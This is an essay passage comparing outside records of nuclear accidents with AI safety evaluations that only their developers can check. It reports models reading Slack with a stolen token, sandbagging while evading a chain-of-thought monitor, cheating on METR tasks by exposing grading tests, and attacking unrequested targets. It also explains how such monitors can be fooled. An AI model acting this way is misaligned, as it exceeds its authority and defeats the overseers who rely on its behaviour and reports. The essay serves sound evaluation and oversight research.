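Secrecy also deprived other plants of a warning. The Fukushima accident began during the same kind of valve work as the Shika accident 21 years later. If Tokyo Electric had reported the accident, the workers at Shika might have known that closing the valves incorrectly could pull rods out of the core. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission's *On Ensuring Transparency and the Public’s Confidence in the Safety Assurance* (2007) similarly criticized Hokuriku Electric for refusing to take part in the industry's system for learning from mistakes.

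### The neutron detectors near Tokai-mura

Fifteen weeks after the Shika accident, Japan had another unintended chain reaction, at a fuel plant in the village of Tokai-mura, north-east of Tokyo. A company called JCO was preparing uranium for an experimental reactor. On 29 and 30 September 1999, its workers poured about 16.6 kilograms of enriched uranium, in solution, into a tank with a limit of 2.4 kilograms. At 10:35 a.m. on the second day, as the last of it went in, the solution became critical.

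JCO had no instruments for measuring neutrons, but others nearby did. *Neutron dose and power released by the JCO criticality accident in Tokai-mura* (Imanaka, 2000) reports that monitoring posts 1.7 and 2.0 kilometres from the site recorded the reaction from its beginning. *Nuclear accident in Tokai, Japan* (Fujimoto and Bhanot, 1999) places the nearer post at a branch of the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, where readings peaked sharply at 10:35. The instrument there easily detected the reaction, although the dose at that distance was only about a tenth of a microsievert over the whole accident.

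Nuclear Engineering International reported that the charts showed the neutron reading spiking at the moment of the accident and then staying slightly above normal for hours. The gamma reading rose from time to time, when the wind carried radioactive gases from JCO past the detector.

These met every part of the definition of an independent trace, and the detectors were not there to check JCO's reports. The detectors also recorded something close to the hazard itself, because the neutrons came directly from the chain reaction.

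JCO itself reported the accident to the government at 11:19, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999). That was 44 minutes after the reaction began, and nobody had raised the alarm based on the neutron readings by then. The readings did, however, make it impossible to deny the accident later.

An independent record is of little use in an emergency if it doesn't reach the people making the decisions. For some hours, the experts who had to respond did not know what they were dealing with. Kanamori, then a safety manager at another nuclear institute in the village, recalls in *JCO Criticality Accident Termination Operation* (2010) that JCO's site manager phoned him at about 12:30 to ask for radiation meters, because JCO had none to use. Kanamori's colleagues pieced together what they could from officials,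 news reports and a monitoring vehicle, and most of them thought a chemical explosion was more likely than a chain reaction. The chart would have helped to settle the question, since a chemical explosion can scatter radioactive material but does not give off a burst of neutrons.

The readings later helped to establish the size of the accident. Imanaka worked backwards from them, allowing for the effects of the air, the ground and the building, and estimated 1.9 × 10¹⁸ fissions, which released about 17 kilowatt-hours in total. Investigators who analysed the solution left in the tank estimated 2.5 × 10¹⁸. The two estimates differ by about a quarter, although one used data from outside the site and the other used material from inside it. At Shika, the company's two scenarios for the peak power differ by a factor of more than seven, and there is no outside measurement to help choose between them.

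### Why one accident was hidden and the other was not

The power figures suggest that the Shika event was more powerful than Tokai-mura, so power probably does not explain the difference between the two cases. Even in Hokuriku Electric's milder scenario, the Shika core would have needed only about two seconds at 32 megawatts to release 17 kilowatt-hours, the energy that Tokai-mura released over the whole accident. Neither site was sending electricity to the grid, so a grid operator could not have noticed either event.

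Shielding probably mattered much more. Builders surround a power reactor with water and thick concrete to absorb its radiation, and most of this shielding was still in place at Shika even with the lids off. JCO's tank stood in a processing building where nobody had expected a chain reaction. The neutrons could get out, and Tokai-mura has so many nuclear sites that there were detectors within two kilometres to register them.

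The chain reaction at Tokai-mura also released radioactive gases, and radiation rose at several nearby monitoring stations. Hokuriku Electric found no such release from Shika, so even a well-placed detector there would probably have had nothing to measure.

JCO had less chance to keep its accident quiet because the reaction lasted longer than the one at Shika. The Shika reaction was over before most of the staff who later discussed it had arrived. The reaction at Tokai-mura continued for about 20 hours because the cooling water around the tank reflected neutrons back into the solution. Stopping it required draining the water, and JCO needed outside help to plan the work. By then the authorities had evacuated about 160 people from the surrounding area and told some 310,000 to stay indoors.

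Above all, the accident badly injured the three workers at the tank. The local fire service took them to hospital, and the ambulance crew also received a measurable dose. Two of the workers later died, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*. Doctors estimated the men's doses from their blood, partly by measuring the radioactive sodium that neutrons had produced in it. Even if the area had had no neutron detectors, JCO would have had to explain the workers' severe radiation sickness to the hospital.

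All this evidence concerned the accident itself and had not revealed the working practices that caused it. Fujimoto and Bhanot reported that JCO had been using an unauthorised procedure for seven or eight years, with steel buckets in place of the approved equipment. Nuclear Engineering International reported that managers had approved the change but kept it from the regulators because they knew the regulators would refuse it. The Labour Ministry inspected the plant once a year, but this part of it had been closed during the previous two inspections. As long as the uranium stayed below the critical amount, the buckets gave off nothing that a neighbour's detector could pick up, and JCO would have looked safe.

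### Chernobyl fallout at a Swedish power station

If a government backs an operator, records held elsewhere in the same country offer little protection. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, the Soviet authorities had still not announced it when staff arrived for the morning shift at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. *Monitoring the fallout* (Jensen and Lindhe, 1986) described how the station's portal monitor, which checks people for radioactive contamination, showed rising levels on the staff who passed through it.

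Forsmark's managers had to consider that their own plant might be leaking. They found contamination on the ground outside and evacuated part of the site. Then similar readings came in from all along the Swedish east coast, which a leak at Forsmark could not easily explain.

The Swedes needed other records to work out where the material had come from. Sweden's defence research institute examined the radioactive substances and established that they came from a reactor accident and not a nuclear bomb. The national weather service calculated daily where the air over Sweden had come from, and its results for that morning pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. The Swedes therefore knew that there had been a serious reactor accident, and roughly in which direction, but they first suspected the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which was much closer than the actual source.

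Forsmark used the portal monitor to protect its staff. Sweden had built a network of about 25 radiation stations in the late 1950s to track fallout from nuclear weapons tests, and kept it running after the fallout declined. None of this equipment was meant to check Soviet reports, and the Soviet government could not change its readings or control where the wind blew.

A smaller release, or wind in another direction, might have left no measurable fallout in Sweden. Investigators also could not tell from fallout what the operators had done wrong. They needed the plant's own records and the people who worked there for that.

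These cases suggest that physical traces expose events that cross a boundary someone else monitors. At Seabrook, the boundary was a door inside the plant, and the security department's computer recorded who went through it. The licensee could use that data to catch an operator, but nobody could use it against the licensee without the licensee's cooperation. At Tokai-mura, neutrons crossed the site fence and reached another institute's detectors. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed a national border, outside the control of the government that had kept quiet about it. The boundary could also be the edge of another company's computer network, as when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. At Shika, three control rods moved a short distance inside a building whose staff all answered to the plant manager, and nothing left the building that an outsider was likely to notice.

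## A safety evaluation designed, run and reported by its developer

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it compared the model's behaviour with that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI wrote, Astra "received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol". Misaligned behaviour here means doing something the user did not ask for and would object to, such as getting around a security control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test in enough detail to trace how OpenAI reached this result.

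### From 54,218 coding tasks to one sentence

The tasks came from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent, to write and repair software. OpenAI selected past conversations in which Codex had used at least one tool and for which OpenAI could reconstruct the files. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had both models write a new ending. Each model attempted each of the 54,218 tasks once.

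The models ran in the normal Codex harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, but the tools were simulated. When Astra tried to open a file or query a database, another language model supplied the reply, sometimes after running code in a copy of the workspace. To test how realistic this was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of endings, one original and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked Astra's simulated ending 42.6 per cent of the time, while random guessing would give 50 per cent. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing to this judge, which was also one of the two models being compared.

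OpenAI's automated monitor then graded the severity of every ending from 0 to 4, judging by the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, a user asked Astra to find out why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access token from the settings of a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system, without asking permission. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor flagged neither model at that level.

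Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063 per cent of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135 per cent). The rate fell by 53 per cent from Sol to Astra, described in the launch summary as "roughly half".

This test compared the model with its predecessor instead of a fixed limit, so a model could do well by improving on a poor predecessor. Other tests in the card do have thresholds. To judge whether Astra could greatly speed up AI research, OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI describes this as below its "indicative threshold" for High capability without giving the threshold's value. For a test of laboratory troubleshooting, it does give the threshold, which is 36.4 per cent, the 80th percentile among 12 human experts. For a newer biology test, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and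 admitted that setting a threshold was difficult.

Vague thresholds are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

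OpenAI made every choice that led to the sentence about Astra. The table lists what someone without access to the company's files could check.

| Step | OpenAI's choice | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | How the released models behave, but not whether they match the versions in the test |
| Tasks | Past conversations of OpenAI staff | Nothing |
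| Harness | Codex with simulated tools | How the released Codex works, but not the simulator |
| Attempts | One per model for each task | Nothing, including whether there were earlier runs |
| Grader | OpenAI's own monitor | Whether a few published examples deserve their grade |
| Yardstick | The previous model's flags | The arithmetic |
| Published sentence | "Roughly half as many flags" | Whether it matches the figures in the card |

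Outsiders can test the released model on tasks of their own, but that produces a new measurement and does not check this one.

### What the difference of 39 flags depends on

Chance alone probably does not explain the result, though the true improvement could be noticeably smaller or larger than half. If the flags are independent, a standard calculation puts Astra's true rate between 31 and 70 per cent of Sol's, with 95 per cent confidence.

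The grader matters more because the two models differ by 39 flags. If the number of serious cases the monitor missed was 39 higher for Astra than for Sol, or about one in every 1,400 tasks, the difference would disappear.

In separate tests, OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is often shorter than Sol's, sometimes almost empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. A monitor that relies on the chain of thought might therefore flag Astra less often even if the two models behaved equally badly. However, monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, and deleting somebody's cloud storage is conspicuous even without the reasoning. Readers cannot tell from the published figures how much of the fall comes from better behaviour and how much from less revealing reasoning.

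The card also shows that minor flags, at levels 1 and 2, fell from 19.46 to 13.62 per cent of tasks, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent. The launch summary omits this detail.

OpenAI published all of this itself, and its launch summary told customers that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. A company that wanted only to flatter its product would probably not have volunteered that. The Critical rating for cybersecurity is weaker evidence of candour, because it also advertises how capable the product is. These disclosures show that OpenAI publishes some unfavourable results, but readers cannot tell from them whether it publishes all of them.

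### Why a test score leaves no physical trace

A reactor scrams whether or not anyone wants a record of it, but the Astra simulation took place only because OpenAI decided to run it. If the company had not run it, no outside record would have shown that it was missing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) raises a related governance worry that developers who must publish what they find about their own practices may avoid looking too closely.

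Misbehaviour inside the test leaves no outside record either. If Astra had used the stolen token on the real Slack, the request would have reached another company's servers, which could have logged it. In the simulation, a language model made up Slack's reply, so Slack had nothing to log. Developers have a good reason to isolate their tests, since this keeps a misbehaving model from harming anyone, but it also prevents outside parties from independently recording what the model did.

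A test uses electricity, which the data centre's supplier can meter. But the chips need power whether they produce a refusal or a working cyberattack. A longer answer takes more energy than a short one, and either may be dangerous. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards took 200,000 hours of computing on a standard type of chip. Power records might help to confirm that a job of that size took place, but they could not show how many of the attacks succeeded. By contrast, a grid operator's meter registers the change when a reactor shuts down from full power.

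Mistakes in a score are also hard to see from outside. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. HealthBench is public, so an outsider who repeated it might have noticed the error. The card for Anthropic's models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 described a change to the grading of a test called BenchCAD. Anthropic later corrected the card, acknowledging that the runs behind its published scores had not yet included the change, a fact nobody could have learned from the scores.

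An important exception is that a test of a dangerous ability can leave evidence with an outside party when it succeeds against real software. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser. Experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI then reported the security holes to the browser's maintainers.

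The maintainers can confirm that the holes were real and new to them, but not that Astra worked without help. The public cannot ask them, because OpenAI is withholding the product's name while systems remain vulnerable, but someone outside OpenAI does have evidence of what the model found. If Astra had failed, the maintainers would have received nothing, and the only evidence of the failure would have been in OpenAI's files. This kind of outside evidence can therefore support a claim that a model is dangerous, but not a claim that it is safe.

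### Choosing among several runs

A developer can repeat a test as often as it likes, and the unpublished runs leave no record outside the company. Publishing only some of the runs can greatly change the reported score, even if every run is genuine. The following example is hypothetical and does not describe anything that OpenAI or another developer is known to have done.

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to 5 per cent of prompts of a certain type, and that its developer tests it on 200 independent prompts. On average, ten answers will be harmful, but the number varies by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

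√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) = 0.0154

or about 1.5 percentage points. Now suppose that the developer runs the test five times, with fresh prompts each time, and publishes the lowest result. For a bell-shaped distribution, the lowest of five draws lies on average 1.16 standard errors below the mean, so the published failure rate will average about 5 − 1.16 × 1.54, or 3.2 per cent. (Counting whole answers instead of using the bell curve gives 3.3.) The model is exactly as harmful as before, and the published figure is one that the test really produced.

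The effect is stronger if a decision depends on a threshold. With a limit of 3 per cent, or six harmful answers out of 200, this model has a 12 per cent chance of passing in a single run and a 48 per cent chance of passing at least one of five runs.

This can happen even if everyone involved honestly believes they are only fixing errors. Test software crashes and graders misread answers, so developers have good reasons to repeat runs, as the HealthBench correction shows. But people look harder for faults when a result disappoints them. If the staff in this example set aside any first run above 5 per cent as suspect and publish the second run whatever the result, the published figure will average 4.4 per cent.

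Reporting only the lowest of five runs would not explain why Astra's flags halved. If a model's true average is 73 flags, the lowest of five runs would average about 63, still far above 34. Choices about which conversations to include, where to draw the line between severity levels and which version of the monitor to use could have changed the result more, and outsiders see only the result that OpenAI published.

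A licensee, by contrast, cannot choose which scrams to report. If its reactor scrams five times, it must notify the NRC of all five.

California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time one of the largest developers violates its own safety framework. But Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and that frameworks often say a company "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit, which might reveal a missing run. A company caught publishing a false score would lose trust as well as face a fine. This must deter some outright lies, but it is less of a deterrent to publishing only the best of several true scores.

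Charnock and colleagues judge that developers "face only weak incentives to mislead" in reports about the models they use internally. They reason that published frameworks create a written record, which regulators can use if a developer's safety claims later prove incomplete or false. They may well be right about incentives, but a claim can prove false only if contrary evidence turns up, and they concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. The deterrent is therefore weakest for scores that leave no record outside the company.

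### An automation index rated by Anthropic's own models

A developer can also use its own models to grade an indicator of its own business. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate was under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

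The index matters for safety because this work includes building and testing later models. As a model leads more of the work, the company's staff rely more on supervising it than on doing the work themselves, and a misaligned model could do more damage before anybody noticed.

As with the Astra simulation, there is no outside record to check the figure against. Leading a piece of work is also harder to define than a scram. If a researcher proposes an experiment and Claude designs it, runs it and drafts the conclusions, two careful people could disagree about who led, much as the NRC and the industry disagreed about the power drop at Hatch. A model can rate thousands of such cases quickly, but if its standard is too generous, the error will affect the whole index.

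If the rater and its instructions stayed the same, the low figure for February means the index was probably not badly inflated at the start. Almost all the work that month was ordinary, so a rater that wrongly credited Claude with leading 10 per cent of ordinary work would have produced a figure of at least about 9 per cent. The August figure could still be inflated, because the amount of borderline work may have grown a great deal in six months.

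It is unclear whether Anthropic would want the number to err high or low. A high figure would impress customers and investors, but it could also draw closer scrutiny from regulators, a risk that Charnock and colleagues note for any developer that discloses how independently its models work. Readers of a scram count at least know that the licensee would prefer it to be low.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose what proportion of changes to their training software a human expert reviews. This would be easier to verify because software teams normally log each change and its reviewer so that they can trace faults later. Such a log is a separate internal record, like the door data at Seabrook, and an inspector with access could count the entries. The inspector would still have to find out whether the reviewers had read what they approved.

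### When a model recognises that it is being tested

An emergency pump starts or fails in the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but a language model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested than it would in ordinary use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it can make test results misleading.

The usual way to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested is to search its chain of thought for signs of that suspicion. In the coding simulation, OpenAI found such signs in 9.6 per cent of Astra's attempts and 2.8 per cent of Sol's. In the original conversations, which were real work, the figure was 0.76 per cent.

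This awareness does not seem to account for the fall in flags. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, all 34 of its flags came from the other 90.4 per cent of tasks. At that rate across all the tasks, it would have received about 38, still roughly half of Sol's 73. When OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown awareness, the fall was slightly larger, at 57 per cent.

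A model may also recognise a test without writing that down. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's conclusion that this model could often tell tests from real use even when it did not put this into words. OpenAI's count would miss such cases, and Astra's shorter reasoning may make them more common.

Models show more awareness of being tested when the tests are designed to tempt them into misbehaving. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, found this awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent when the model reasoned for longest. According to the system card, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, given this awareness and the three days it had for testing.

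A model's awareness that it is being tested can also grow during training. Apollo and OpenAI found that it rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. If a model misbehaves less in a test at the end of such a run than at the start, the score does not show whether its character has improved or it has become better at recognising tests. OpenAI suggests treating a test in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like one whose questions it has already seen in training.

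The opposite problem arises in tests of dangerous abilities, where a model could hide what it can do by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also instructed Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

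Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment is not evidence that it would do so unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This makes a score below a threshold, such as the 32 bugs out of 41, less reassuring. OpenAI also describes its capability scores as lower bounds, since better tools or longer runs could bring out more ability than its tests did.

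### Why a clean result cannot rule out a hidden tendency

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalize this difficulty in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that has a harmful tendency but conceals it during every test produces the same answers as a model that never had it, so the results cannot show which of the two models the tester has.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden harmful tendency, then gives it 200 prompts and sees no sign of one. If a model with the tendency would always conceal it, the probability stays at 10 per cent, because the result would be clean either way. If such a model would slip up once in 1,000 prompts on average, it had an 82 per cent chance of getting through all 200, and the probability falls only to 8.3 per cent. After 5,000 clean prompts, it falls below 0.1 per cent. More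 testing helps only if the model sometimes slips up, so the tester needs to know how well the model can conceal things, which is difficult to learn from the same tests.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has an ability, and often adequate for narrower questions such as demographic bias. Astra's Critical rating is a claim of the first kind, since breaking into a hardened browser shows that a model can do it. They object to using such tests to claim that a model lacks an ability or property. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This may be an accurate report of what Anthropic observed, but behavioural tests cannot support it as a claim about everything the model might do.

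The term *fragile assurance* applies to a safety claim, even a true one, if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions. It also applies if the evidence, by its nature, does not support the step from what the developer observed to what it claims.

Outsiders cannot check the claim that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol, because they don't have the conversations, the simulator or the monitor, but the claim stays close to the evidence. The launch summary places it under the broader claim that Astra is "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", which outsiders cannot check either and which goes beyond that evidence. Flags from one company's coding work reveal little about how a model will treat millions of other users, and OpenAI cautions that the simulation is more informative about risks inside the company than outside it. Other tests in the card support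 the broader claim, but OpenAI designed and ran most of those as well.

No inspection proves that a reactor has no undiscovered fault, and the NRC does not demand such proof before a plant may run, so it might seem unfair to ask an AI developer to prove that something is absent. Nuclear engineers, however, can examine a pump's parts as well as its performance, and they understand how those parts wear out. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is examining the calculations inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, simple statistical tools that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

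Those results came from cases where the researchers already knew which answers were deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone. The methods also require access to a model's internal workings, which developers do not routinely give independent evaluators.

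## Outside re-tests of AI models

People who cannot examine a model's internal workings can still test how it behaves after its release. Anyone with an account can give the model much the same test that its developer gave it, as many times as they can afford, whereas nobody can repeat the accident at Shika to find out how much power the reactor reached.

A re-test produces a new record but cannot recover the old one. In the earlier example, a developer runs a test five times, with 200 prompts each time, and publishes the lowest failure rate, about 3.2 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent. An outsider who repeats the test with 200 prompts will usually get a figure between 2 and 8 per cent, a range too wide to show whether the published rate is wrong. With 2,000 prompts, the outsider can place the true rate between roughly 4 and 6 per cent, which gives customers a better estimate. But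 the outsider still cannot show that the developer picked its best run, because a single run would give 3 per cent or lower about one time in eight. Even correcting the published score requires a re-test that measures the same thing as the original.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one harness and 99.9 per cent on another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

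The standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It shows the model the game and lets it carry forward whatever notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

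The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning-effort setting did. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on that setting. On the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, including no reasoning effort.

Both scores are genuine. The standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with its developer's own tools. The higher score is probably more useful for judging danger, since a competent attacker would use whatever tools worked best.

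OpenAI had objected to the standard harness before it released Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses under separate labels and publishes its testing code.

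Accounts of the results soon left out which harness had been used. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admitted making the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol, while the mismatched figures suggest nearly 13 times. OpenAI's launch page quoted an ARC Prize official as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels, but the quotation does not mention that this figure came from the Provider Adapter.

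### Two disputes from 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and it scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it.

Epoch offered explanations other than exaggeration. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing time, and it might have tested o3 on an earlier version of the collection, with 180 problems instead of 290. ARC Prize added that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December. Both scores may therefore have been accurate, but customers could not buy the model that scored 25 per cent.

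Epoch was not fully independent either, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open about this.

The other dispute concerned LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second on the site's leaderboard. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score came from an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena responded that Meta should have made this clearer. When LMArena added the released version to the leaderboard, that version ranked around 32nd.

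In both cases, outsiders found the gap within days of the release because they could test the product themselves. A developer that expects outside testing has a reason not to overstate a score on a public test. This deterrent hardly applies to the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, which nobody outside OpenAI can run.

### How cheating changed METR's estimate

Even a well-equipped outsider may be unable to get a reliable number. METR, a non-profit research group, gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. It fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this measures human working time, not how long the model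 can run.

METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

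METR then had to decide how to score these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

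In the dispute over the power drop at Hatch, everyone could also agree on the readings and still disagree about what to count. But that dispute concerned a few percentage points of power, whereas METR's highest estimate is about 24 times its lowest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the same problem as METR. It reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

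METR still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. Because its own measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared with it. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it was not fully independent.

OpenAI also had some control over what METR could publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. Both sides informally understood that this review was only to protect confidential information, and METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's earlier report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,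 included the same notice.

A veto can distort the public record even if every published report is honest. If developers approved favourable reports and blocked the others, readers would see only good results, much as if a developer published only its best runs. There is no sign that OpenAI did this to METR, but readers would struggle to find out if it had.

### Four conditions for a useful re-test

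These cases suggest what an outsider needs in order to check a developer's claim:

- The outsider must test the same model, with the same harness and settings.
- The developer must not have seen the test questions, or the model may have learned the answers in training.
- The outsider needs enough access to run the test properly and to see how the model reached its results.
- The outsider must be free to publish the result, whether or not the developer likes it.

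Test questions are hard to keep secret. After a perfect score on one public test, OpenAI itself raised the possibility of contamination, meaning that the questions had leaked into training, and built a newer set. ARC Prize bases its official scores on unpublished puzzles, which its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls "semi-private". They are not fully private because, if a model runs only on its developer's computers, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles there to test it and rely on the developer not to train on them.

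A developer can also change a model without changing its name. In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. It adds that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its graders and test data change too. If an outsider re-tests Sol months after its release and gets a worse result than the one in its original card, the original score may have been wrong or the model may have changed since. Llama 4 did not have this problem, because Meta let people download the released model and could not alter their copies. For models that run only on the developer's computers, the developer would have to keep dated versions available.

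If a developer never releases a model, the public cannot test it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but withheld it after internal tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quoted the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. Outsiders cannot find out how far short it fell. A developer can still use an unreleased model internally, where a misaligned one could do damage.

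Developers sometimes let selected organisations test a model before release. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A rival has a motive both to look hard for faults and to exaggerate them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, which a biased rival would be unlikely to report. It also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in tasks involving external tools, so even a willing and expert tester could not be sure of using the right settings.

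AISI has had early access to many models, but for its first two years the public saw little of what it found. In December 2025, AISI said it had evaluated more than 30 models and shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It has since published much more, including results that OpenAI probably did not welcome.

Some tests also require the developer to switch off safeguards. OpenAI runs its models alongside classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and actions. If an ordinary customer tests whether Astra will attack another company's computers and it doesn't, the model may have declined or a classifier may have stopped it. Only testers who get a version without the classifiers from OpenAI can tell which happened.

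### Opposite results on staying in scope

OpenAI states in its safety overview that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol went out of scope in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. AISI tested the same tendency in a different way and found that Astra was worse.

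AISI ran its test before the release, with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reports that it gave the models a cybersecurity test in which other language models simulated everything around them. It wanted to see whether the tested models would also attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack. AISI had a particular reason to check this, because it has disclosed that some agents in one of its earlier tests acted against real organisations on the live internet.

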